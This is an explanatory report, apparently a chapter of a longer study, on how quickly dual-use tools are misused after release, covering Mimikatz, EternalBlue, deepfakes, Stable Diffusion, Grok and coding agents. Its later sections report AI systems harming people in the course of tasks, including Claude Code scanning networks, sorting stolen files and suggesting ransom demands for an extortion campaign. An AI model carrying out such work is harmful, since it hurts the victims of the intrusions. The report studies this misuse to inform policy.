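Companies pay testers to break into their networks before criminals do, and the testers share their tools. The best known is Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks that the American researcher H. D. Moore released in 2003. The date of its first serious misuse is uncertain. The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 and eventually reached millions, and researchers at the security firm McAfee found that it contained code from Metasploit, so Metasploit's onset lag is at most five years. Criminals had probably used it earlier, in break-ins that nobody investigated closely.

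Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from the memory of a Windows computer, is better documented. The Center for Internet Security's *Mimikatz* dates the first version to 2007 and says its French author, Benjamin Delpy, made it public to prove that Microsoft had to change how Windows handled passwords. CIO's *What is Mimikatz?* says he released it in 2011, after Microsoft had dismissed his report of the weakness. Most accounts put the release in the spring.

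In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins et al., 2012), an investigation for the Dutch government, dates the break-in to 17 June and reports Mimikatz files from 20 June. The intruder forged hundreds of certificates. An attacker then used a forged Google certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. The onset lag is a few weeks, or up to four years if the 2007 version was already circulating.

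How much Mimikatz contributed is uncertain. The intruder had several other password tools, and one administrator's password was weak enough to crack easily. The break-in might well have succeeded even if Delpy had not published Mimikatz.

DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July 2011, when staff repaired a routine test and it found certificates that were missing from the company's records. They revoked the forged certificates they knew about and thought the matter was over. The breach became public after 28 August, when a Gmail user asked on a Google forum why his browser was warning him about a certificate. The company was bankrupt within a month. Its logs were of little help to investigators because they were stored on servers the intruder controlled, so a lack of suspicious entries was not evidence that nothing had happened. Microsoft stopped Windows keeping logon passwords in readable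 form by default in October 2013, with Windows 8.1, more than two years after the DigiNotar breach.

Hidden Tear is a more awkward case because its author published working ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands money for the key. Utku Sen, a Turkish programmer, posted the simple program for teaching in August 2015. In January 2016 the security firm Trend Micro reported that criminals were spreading a modified copy through a hacked website in Paraguay, so the first known misuse came within five months. It is unclear whether those early infections reached a hundred victims, so the time to the first serious misuse is uncertain. Sen said he had deliberately left a weakness in the encryption so that victims could recover their files, but anyone who understood the code could fix it. He later withdrew the code, but criminals kept building variants from copies. Developers of open-source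 image generators cannot recall copies of their software either.

These lags are much shorter than those for dynamite or the drone, but the comparison is a little unfair because the software tools were ready to use. Alexander Keith had to commission a clockwork timer and pack a barrel before he could use his explosive for murder. The intruder at DigiNotar downloaded a program that already did what he wanted, because a realistic test of a network's security uses the same techniques as a real break-in.

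### How many groups reuse them

*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) combines two public catalogues of hacking groups, Malpedia and one by the American research organisation MITRE. Together they cover 807 groups, mostly state-backed but including some large criminal gangs. Saha and her colleagues found that investigators often could not identify a group by its habits, partly because so many groups use the same tools.

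| Software | What it is | Groups known to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mimikatz | Free password extractor | 46 |
| PsExec | Microsoft utility for administrators | 31 |
| Cobalt Strike | Commercial product for security testers | 26 |
| Empire | Free tool for controlling machines after a break-in | 15 |
| Ping | Standard network utility | 13 |

The catalogues record 46 of 807 groups, under 6 per cent, as having used Mimikatz. They list no software for two-thirds of the groups, usually because few people have written about them, so this figure badly understates the reuse. Among the 264 groups with any software on record, the share is 17 per cent. MITRE studies fewer groups more closely. Its part of the data covered 152 groups, and if nearly all the 46 are among them, as seems likely, the share there is about 30 per cent. Investigators also recognise a famous tool more easily than one they have never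 seen, which biases the figures upwards.

MITRE keeps *Mimikatz* (2017) up to date, and by May 2026 its list had grown to 52 groups, including Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean state hackers as well as ransomware gangs.

Other counts also show that reuse is common. Information Security Buzz (2020) reported that the researcher Paul Litvak had traced the use of 129 free attack tools by attackers ranging from petty malware gangs to state groups. Many of the tools are code libraries that an attacker builds into a larger program, so they don't appear under their own names. In *Advanced Pasta Threat*, Litvak (2020) describes compiling dozens of libraries into every form they might take and searching his employer's malware database for matches. In 2018 the cyber security agencies of five governments issued a joint report, CISA's *Publicly Available Tools Seen in Cyber Incidents Worldwide*,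 on five publicly available tools, including Mimikatz and Empire.

For its *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020* (2021), Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about hackers, scanned the internet for servers that attackers use to control the machines they have broken into. It found more than 10,000 in 2020, and over 40 per cent of its detections were open-source tools. Some of those servers must have belonged to hired testers, whose traffic looks much like that of attackers. Over half of the servers appeared in no public source, which suggests how much a history based on published reports can miss.

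These counts do not measure how many attacks would have failed without the tools. Intezer's *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* argues that weak groups use free tools because they cannot write their own, and that advanced groups use them to save effort. If so, publication increases the number of weak attackers but only saves advanced groups effort. Charging for a tool does not keep it from criminals. Recorded Future cites research by PwC and BlackBerry which found that most of the Cobalt Strike installations they could examine were running pirated or trial copies.

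### Leaked attack code

Mirai is a program that takes over badly secured cameras and home routers and uses them to flood a target with traffic. One of its creators posted the source code on a hackers' forum on 30 September 2016. Three weeks later, on 21 October, Mirai-infected devices attacked Dyn, an American company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of the day. The intended target was Sony's PlayStation network. A person who was a minor at the time later pleaded guilty to taking part in the attack with a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) adapted from Mirai.

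Harmful use of EternalBlue surfaced four weeks after its release. EternalBlue is attack code for a flaw in Windows, and the US National Security Agency is widely believed to have written it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it on 14 April 2017. The WannaCry ransomware, which used EternalBlue to spread between computers, broke out on 12 May. It hit more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. In June another worm, NotPetya, combined EternalBlue with Mimikatz and did far more damage than WannaCry.

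The three- and four-week intervals for Mirai and EternalBlue measure how long people who already had the skill and the motive took to pick up a better weapon. Before Mirai was leaked, its creators had used it that September for very large attacks, including one on the journalist Brian Krebs, so its onset lag is negative by the definitions used for the other technologies. EternalBlue also had no peaceful use that could have delayed harm. People sometimes quote these intervals as proof that a dangerous technology now has only weeks before somebody misuses it, but they are poor evidence about a product like the Phantom drone, which most buyers want for something else.

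These two leaks are also the most famous of their time, and they are famous because disaster followed so quickly. Plenty of other leaked attack code has led to little harm, or to harm only years later, and those cases are rarely cited. For a developer of AI models, the closest parallel is probably the theft or leak of a system already built for attacks, and there it would be sensible to assume that harm would follow within weeks. The record of Mimikatz and Metasploit is somewhat more relevant to a general-purpose model, though they too are tools for breaking into computers.

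### Flaws that nobody had noticed

Heartbleed was a programming mistake in OpenSSL, the free software that protected a large share of the world's secure websites. It let an outsider read scraps of a server's memory, which could include passwords. The version containing the flaw came out on 14 March 2012, and its discoverers announced it on 7 April 2014, a little over two years later. Durumeric and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), found no evidence of large-scale attacks before the announcement, but they detected the first attempts within a day of it. That week somebody used the flaw to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

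The flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep logs, lasted longer. It was released in September 2013, and an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it privately more than eight years later, on 24 November 2021. The internet company Cloudflare found traces of an attack from 1 December, eight days before the flaw, known as Log4Shell, became public. The volunteers who maintain Log4j had been working on the repair in the open, which may have alerted an attacker to the flaw. Saha and colleagues link 28 hacking groups to Log4Shell.

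The flaw in XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression tools, was deliberate. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending in small improvements in late 2021, gained the trust of the overworked maintainer, and in February 2024 released a version containing a hidden backdoor into servers that ran it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, investigated why his logins were taking half a second longer than usual and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the release and well over two years after Jia Tan's first contribution. Most large systems had not yet installed the affected version. No victim is known, so this counts as a minor misuse under the working rule, although it came close to being a very large one.

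| Case | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploit | Release, 2003 | Conficker, November 2008 | 5 years at most |
| Mimikatz | Release, 2011 | DigiNotar, June 2011 | Probably weeks |
| Hidden Tear | Release, August 2015 | Known criminal use, by January 2016 | 5 months at most |
| Mirai | Leak, 30 September 2016 | Dyn, 21 October 2016 | 3 weeks |
| EternalBlue | Leak, 14 April 2017 | WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | 4 weeks |
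| Heartbleed | Flawed release, March 2012 | Announcement, April 2014 | 2 years |
| Log4Shell | Flawed release, September 2013 | Private report, November 2021 | 8 years |
| XZ backdoor | Compromised release, February 2024 | Discovery, March 2024 | 5 weeks |

Only the first three rows give the time from a dual-use product's release to its misuse. The Log4j flaw went unnoticed for eight years, and it did no harm for most of that time because attackers had missed it too.

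In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it is publicly disclosed. They found 18 flaws exploited this way, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and for as long as 30 months. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose as much as 100,000-fold.

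Ablon and Bogart, in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied more than 200 flaws that a private group had found and kept to itself. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, though a quarter lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a given year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of them. The 6.9-year average differs from Bilge and Dumitraş's because they could see only flaws that attackers had used widely enough to leave traces on ordinary computers, and careful owners seldom or never use a secret flaw. Both studies are old, and neither measures how long flaws last now that AI systems also search code.

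### From disclosure to exploitation

More recent statistics come from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. It measures time-to-exploit, which it defines as the interval between the release of a patch, or repair, for a software flaw and the first known attack using that flaw. The blogger xm4ch1ne (2026) compiles Mandiant's averages in *The find-fix asymmetry*: 63 days for 2018–19, 44 for 2020, 32 for 2021–22, 5 for 2023, minus 1 for 2024 and an estimated minus 7 for 2025. A negative number means that, on average, the attack came before the patch.

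An average can't show that exploitation now "routinely" precedes the patch, although Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) reads the latest figure that way. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average is minus seven days, even though the patch came first in nine of the ten cases. Exploitation before a patch is also not new, as the 312 days in the 2012 study show. Still, the fall from 63 days is too large and too steady to be an accident of averaging.

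| Whose figure | What it measures | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch to first known attack, average | 63 days (2018–19) | −7 days (estimate) |
| Rapid7 | Publication to listing by the US government, median | 8.5 days (a year earlier) | 5 days |
| Rapid7 | The same, average | 61 days (a year earlier) | 28.5 days |
| Flashpoint | Time to exploit, by its own method | 745 days (2020) | 44 days |

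Mandiant's time-to-exploit figure for 2020 is 44 days, while the security firm Flashpoint's is 745, according to ThreatCluster's *Time to Exploit Vulnerabilities Drops 94% in Five Years* (2026). Because the figures differ so much, each should be quoted with its method. The security firm Rapid7, whose results appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*, uses the date on which CISA, the American cyber security agency, adds a flaw to its list of those under attack, so its interval also shrinks if officials update the list faster. All these averages leave out flaws that attackers will first exploit years from now, and more of those flaws date from recent years. Still, all the series show exploitation getting faster, and Rapid7 also counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws under confirmed attack in 2025, up from 71 the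 year before.

Infosecurity Magazine attributes the speed-up in 2025 to AI and automation. AI must be contributing by now, since it can do much of the slow work of turning a published fix into an attack, and attackers do use AI agents. But half of the fall in Mandiant's figure, from 63 days to 32, came before ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, and the early chatbots can hardly explain the drop to 5 days in 2023. Shared tools, a larger criminal market and better detection of attacks are more likely causes of those declines. None of the published series separates AI-assisted attacks from the rest, so the size of AI's contribution since 2024 is a guess.

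xm4ch1ne estimates that organisations take roughly 48 to 76 days to repair serious flaws, with no sign of improvement.

### Should anyone publish attack tools?

Litvak summarises a long-running debate among security specialists. Critics say free tools equip criminals and save them the expense of developing their own. Supporters say publishing the tools teaches defenders, equips legitimate testers and helps train newcomers in a profession short of staff. When he wrote, Litvak thought there was very little evidence for either view, and his own map shows only how widely attackers use the tools.

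*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the case for openness to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a design makes an attacker's work harder. Relying on secrecy is a problem because a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and outsiders who might have found it never look. Most researchers have settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes after a delay for repairs. Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and developers repair it promptly. A flaw in the open-source library Log4j, for example, went unrepaired for eight years.

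RAND found that outsiders discovered only one in eighteen flaws each year. At least for well-hidden flaws, this is evidence against the standard reply to critics that attackers would find the flaw anyway. It is not decisive, because the count misses rivals who find the same flaw and keep quiet. Saha and colleagues report that public attack code exists for nine of the ten flaws that the most groups use. This does not show that publication led to the attacks, because the flaws are in programs like Microsoft Office, which attackers would have wanted to break regardless, and some of the code was probably published after the attacks.

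Governments and companies have mostly tried to restrict the worst uses without banning the tools. In 2007, Germany made it a crime to produce or distribute programs whose purpose is hacking. Security researchers feared prosecution, but in 2009 the Constitutional Court held that the law did not cover dual-use tools. In March 2021, GitHub, the largest host of open-source code and a Microsoft subsidiary, removed a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Microsoft's mail servers while criminals were breaking into thousands of those servers. After protests, GitHub changed its rules to explicitly permit dual-use security research, but kept the right to restrict code being used in an ongoing attack.

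The same dispute arose in AI in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. The company's critics borrowed their arguments from computer security. One of the students who replicated the model pointed out that researchers who find a software flaw often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months. Shevlane and Dafoe think the critics were wrong to borrow these arguments. They weigh how much publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders, which depends on whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway and could use it, and on whether an effective defence exists and can spread.

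They argue that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use an idea but not to discover it, the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made code extends this zone to less skilled people, as Hidden Tear did for ransomware. Software also gives defenders an unusual advantage, because its maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. They contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems for buildings, which a researcher published in 2003 and which could be fixed only by replacing the locks.

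Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse resembles the problem with locks more than the problem with software. A criminal who imitates an executive's voice on the phone exploits people's habit of trusting familiar voices, which no patch can fix. Programs that detect AI output offer some defence, but an attacker can train against them. When researchers filtered the output of Grover, a fake news generator, through a detector, the articles that got through were harder to catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software.

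Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that disclosure helps defenders more in software than in AI, because software flaws can be patched. The argument is sound for fake voices and fake news, but it overstates how well disclosure works for software. Delpy was right about the weakness that Mimikatz exposed, but Microsoft took two years to change Windows, and dozens of groups have kept using the tool. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing mainly about text generators, and their argument does not apply to every AI model. A model that finds flaws in code is more like Metasploit, since a software company can run it on its own products first and send out fixes. The protection depends on how fast customers install them. WannaCry spread through the EternalBlue flaw eight weeks after Microsoft had published a patch.

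## Image, video and voice generators

Faking a picture of somebody takes even less preparation than breaking into a network with ready-made tools. A person who wants a fake nude of a classmate needs only a photograph, which the classmate has usually posted online. Benjamin Shultz, who researches deepfake sexual abuse, describes apps that turn an ordinary headshot or holiday snap into a fake within seconds. The picture itself is harmful, so nobody has to turn the product into a weapon, as the Islamic State did with shop-bought drones. Voice cloning is nearly as easy, because anyone who gives speeches or posts videos has already supplied a recording.

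People therefore misused these generators within days of release, and in one case before it. Harm on a large scale usually took months longer.

### Face-swapping and its successors

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. "Deepfake" now means any realistic AI fake of a real person. According to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created as a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, VICE's technology site Motherboard published the first in-depth article about him that December, and by mid-January 2018 other Reddit users had built FakeApp, a program that made his method easy to use. The inventor was the first to misuse the method, so the onset lag is slightly negative, as it was for the Mirai program.

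Reddit and the video-clip site Gfycat had started removing the videos by 31 January 2018, a response lag of about seven weeks, according to The Next Web's *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit* (2018). The makers moved elsewhere. The website MrDeepFakes opened in 2018 and had 12 million monthly users by late 2023. It closed only in May 2025, after a company it depended on stopped working with it.

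Deepfakes probably met the hundred-person test during 2018, although nobody kept a list of victims. The research company Deeptrace counted about 8,000 deepfake videos online that December and nearly twice as many seven months later, almost all pornographic.

MIT Technology Review (2020) reports that easily accessible apps that could "strip" any woman in a photograph appeared within about a year of the first articles. The best known was DeepNude. Its maker withdrew it in June 2019, a day after Motherboard wrote about it, but copies were already in circulation. Sensity, formerly Deeptrace, reported in October 2020 that users of a Telegram bot, apparently built on the same software, had publicly shared fake nudes of about 100,000 women by the end of July 2020.

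### Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022 for anyone to download. A copy meant for researchers had leaked onto the forum 4chan earlier that month, and users were already making nude pictures of celebrities with it. Minor misuse therefore took days at most to surface.

Evidence of worse uses took longer to appear. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline for images of child sexual abuse, first confirmed AI-made examples in May and June 2023, nine to ten months after the release. In September its analysts found more than 20,000 AI images posted in one month to a single hidden forum, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. Offenders mostly used open image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The research firm Graphika reported that 34 "nudify" sites drew 24 million visitors in September 2023, and attributed the sites' growth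 to open image models.

September 2023, thirteen months after release, is therefore a reasonable date for the first serious misuse, though the hundredth victim may well have come months earlier. Some of the children in the pictures did not exist, and nobody knows how many were real.

Stability AI had already made its first change in November 2022, when it released a new version trained on data filtered to remove sexual images. Many users complained and kept using the old one.

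### Cloned voices and faked video

ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning service to the public in late January 2023. Within about a week, anonymous users were posting clips that used cloned celebrity voices to make racist and violent remarks. The company acknowledged the misuse on 30 January and soon limited cloning to customers who had given payment details. It could impose this limit because it hosted the model, and it said it could trace any clip to the account that made it.

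A year later, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. ElevenLabs suspended the account within days. On 8 February 2024, eighteen days after the calls, the US communications regulator ruled that its restrictions on automated calls covered AI voices. If people who heard the message count as victims, the service's onset lag is one year. It was also unclear whether voters who saw the Internet Research Agency's ads counted as victims.

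Criminals had already done far worse with earlier voice-cloning tools. In January 2020 a manager in Hong Kong approved transfers of up to $35 million after a phone call in which, according to investigators in the United Arab Emirates, fraudsters used a clone of a company director's voice. The release of ElevenLabs is better seen as the date voice cloning reached the mass market, as the Phantom's release was for drones, because it made good clones cheap and easy to produce.

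Fraud is now the most common kind of case in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists advertisements used to defraud 5,000 Swedish investors of 500 million kronor, about $50 million. Of the 109 records added between February and April 2026, Atherton counts 22 about scams using synthetic media and 11 about sexual images. The archive is a poor guide to timing, because its staff were also adding older cases they had missed, and in many entries the material is described only as "purportedly" AI-generated. Investment scammers used photographs of celebrities long before they had video, so some of the Swedish investors would have lost their money anyway.

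Video generators have a shorter record. OpenAI released its Sora 2 app on 30 September 2025 and blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr about two weeks later, after users had made degrading clips and his family had complained. In February 2026, a fake video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, made with the generator Seedance 2.0, drew complaints from Hollywood. Both episodes fall well below the threshold for serious misuse.

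### Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has generated images since August 2024. Users of the social network X can address it in public posts. In May 2025, reports appeared of users asking it to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results as public replies that the women could see.

On 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Atherton dates the incident to 25 December, so the misuse may have begun a few days before the feature was released. The British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in the eleven days after the release and estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the rate as 190 a minute. The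 New York Times (2026) estimated a lower total of 1.8 million, counting only images of women.

Both figures are counts of sexualised images, some of which presumably showed people who had consented or who did not exist. The estimate of 23,000 images of children is based on about a hundred images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. These uncertainties don't affect the date, because at either rate the number of victims must have passed a hundred almost immediately.

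Grok had therefore produced its first offensive edits at least seven months before the harm became widespread. During that time, anyone could have seen that it would make them. The model hardly needed to improve for the harm to spread, because the new feature let millions of people commit the same abuse with one click.

X restricted Grok's image replies to paying users on 9 January 2026, eleven days after the feature appeared, and added technical limits on 14 January. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. The standalone app reportedly continued to generate undressed images of people, and users were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok in June. xAI hosted the model, had complete records and faced public complaints from victims, so like Facebook in Myanmar, it did not need better detection tools.

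| Technology | Release | First known misuse | First serious misuse | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapping | By January 2018 | Late 2017 | Probably 2018 | January 2018 |
| DeepNude | June 2019 | June 2019 | By July 2020 | June 2019 |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | August 2022 | By September 2023 | November 2022 |
| ElevenLabs | January 2023 | January 2023 | January 2024, if deceived voters count | By early February 2023 |
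| Grok photo editing | December 2025 | December 2025 (May 2025 for earlier edits) | Late December 2025 | January 2026 |

### What an open release changes

Stable Diffusion's developer can't see how people use the model on their own computers, so the dates for its misuse come from users' own posts, a hotline and researchers. Someone who made abuse images at home and never shared them would not appear in these records, so the true lag between release and first misuse may be shorter.

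In May 2024 US prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. Police found him because he sent some of the images through Instagram, which reported his account. He would probably not have been charged if he had kept them all to himself.

Hosted and downloadable generators differ most in how companies can respond after release. When fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, Microsoft changed its hosted image generator, Designer, for every user. Runway, which had published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, deleted it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people had copies and put them back online.

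Hugging Face also hosts small web apps called Spaces that run open models. It prohibits sexual images made without consent, but The Next Web reports that an audit by the research group AI Forensics found only 3 per cent of the Spaces examined moderated their own output. The lead researcher said most of those tested could make such images and that people were using them to do so. Closing a nudify app leaves its underlying model available to other apps. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found at least two large nudify sites sending photos to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

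### Were thousands of open models used for crime?

Early in 2026, a more alarming claim about open-weight models circulated. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, an AI-generated summary, says hackers are exploiting thousands of them for scams, disinformation and child abuse material. The claim traces back to *Silent Brothers*, a study by Censys, which scans the internet, and SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company.

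Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 computers in 130 countries running open-weight models that any stranger could access. The owners were using Ollama, a program meant for running models privately, and needed to change only one setting to expose the models. At least 201 of the machines used a standard set of instructions for removing the model's safety limits.

A Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026) adds that the researchers could read the operators' instructions for about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those could enable harm. If the same proportions hold for machines, that is about 3,300, which may be the source of the "thousands" in the story. One of the researchers told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal", but the published study measured exposure and did not count crimes or victims. It also covered language models, which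 produce text rather than pictures.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) provides firmer evidence of crime. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Cohen and Fogel's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions by people looking for exposed AI systems, in a campaign that resold the access it obtained. This was theft of computing power, and it is unknown what the buyers did with it. Exposed models therefore have a dated instance of minor misuse but remain a censored case for serious misuse.

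### The law catches up

Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover fakes in July 2019, about nineteen months after Motherboard's first article. Laws like this punish people who share the images. On 2 December 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on the tools that make them.

Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the outrage over Grok. The EU institutions agreed on the ban on 7 May 2026 (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). Member states' governments approved the text on 29 June, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), and it was signed on 8 July. Four months from scandal to agreement is fast for the EU, and was possible partly because lawmakers could add the ban to a bill already under negotiation.

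| Recognition counted from | To political agreement | To application |
|---|---|---|
| First article on face-swapping, December 2017 | 8 years 5 months | Almost 9 years |
| First article on DeepNude, June 2019 | 6 years 10 months | 7 years 5 months |
| Grok, early January 2026 | 4 months | 11 months |

Seven years is the fairest figure for this law, since journalists had described the nudification app DeepNude, and its maker had withdrawn it, by June 2019. The first response to nudification came much sooner, because DeepNude's maker acted within a day. Regulators had also acted piecemeal before the ban. MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025) reports that Italy's data protection authority stopped the nudify service Clothoff from processing Italians' data in October 2025.

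The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits marketing systems intended to make child abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general-purpose systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, a description that fits Grok in January. When users get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the text mentions open-source releases. That concession is sensible, but it weakens the ban most for open-source releases, where misuse is hardest to see.

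In October Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) had already urged the EU, in *Targeted and Ignored*, to make sure the ban covered misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked one in six of the women to deepfake pornography. That count includes women whose names merely appeared in search results or on pages advertising nudify apps. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were online at the time. American and British rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, but the EU sets no fixed deadline.

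Fines under the ban can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, officials asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. That morning Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites from Germany and Italy. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the only one to disappear was governed by Estonian law. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU.

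Mantzarlis also uploaded an AI-generated portrait to ten sites. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. The sites mostly ask users to tick a box confirming consent. Since the woman in the portrait did not exist, the test does not prove that the sites would break the law with a real photo, though it is hard to see what would stop them. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need to see how the sites process uploads, or get legal permission to test them with photos donated by real people.

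## Chatbots and coding agents

Early misuse was much less evident with text generators than with image generators. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it warned of misuses including fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. It published only the smallest version that day, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. Meanwhile it watched for abuse and worked with outside researchers, some of whom tested whether extremists could use the model for propaganda. When the full model came out, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, only some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing.

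### What GPT-2's quiet nine months showed

OpenAI was probably right. No serious misuse of GPT-2 has come to light in the almost eight years since its release, so it is a censored case, and any lag is longer than that. The model's text often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, and a spammer could hire people who wrote better.

The lack of reported abuse in those months was still weaker evidence than it seemed, because people ran GPT-2 on their own computers and OpenAI could learn of abuse only if somebody noticed it or talked about it. In late October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write about a thousand comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a US government website as if they came from the public. They made up more than half of all the comments on the proposal. Weiss then withdrew them and published the experiment, but a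 lobbyist who did the same would have kept it secret.

The staged release also meant that OpenAI had mostly been monitoring the use of weaker versions. When the full model came out, the next largest had been available for eleven weeks. The only model of the full size available to the public before then was the replica made by the two students at Brown University.

The misuse that OpenAI feared did happen, but with better models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes a network of about 70 fake news sites that a French advertising agency ran with Claude's help. The agency registered the domains in mid-2025, more than six years after GPT-2 appeared, and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The sites seem to have drawn few real readers.

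### From ChatGPT to Claude Code

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In early January 2023 the security firm Check Point published posts from criminal forums in which users shared malicious code that they said ChatGPT had helped them write. One man said the encryption script he posted on 21 December was the first script he had written. Minor misuse appeared about three weeks after release and became public within six weeks.

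The first serious misuse of a chatbot is much harder to date, because a chatbot usually provides only part of the means to do harm. Dynamite caused all the deaths at Bremerhaven, but a fraudster who has ChatGPT polish an email might have fooled the same people without it. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed the accounts of five state-linked hacking groups, which had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as translation, debugging code and drafting phishing messages. These groups had done serious harm for years, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it, if any, depended on the models.

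Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a clearer case. A Chinese hacking group used Claude as a technical adviser and programmer throughout a nine-month campaign against Vietnam and appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases. The campaign must have begun by about November 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

Besides giving advice, a coding agent runs commands on a computer and uses the results to choose its next step. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a preview in February 2025 and for general use in May. In July, according to The Hacker News (2025), a criminal used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish the data unless they paid.

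Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal move through the victims' networks and sorted the stolen files. It also analyzed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. The criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid, but the criminal stole thousands of people's personal records, which meets the hundred-person test. The onset lag for Claude Code is therefore five months from the preview, or two months from general release.

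Anthropic noticed a larger operation in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it two months later, attributing it to a Chinese state-backed group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the spies broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools and let it choose and carry out many of the steps itself.

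| Product | Release | First known misuse | First serious misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | None reported by OpenAI by November 2019 | None known |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | December 2022 | Uncertain |
| Claude Code | February 2025 (preview) | By July 2025 | July 2025 |

### How long the operations ran

A provider can read its own logs, so it should be able to stop misuse far sooner than an explosives factory could. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic's automated checks banned two of four accounts that North Korean hackers had just opened, before the hackers had entered any prompts. The hackers abandoned the other two. Other operations, however, lasted much longer.

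| Operation | Known duration |
|---|---|
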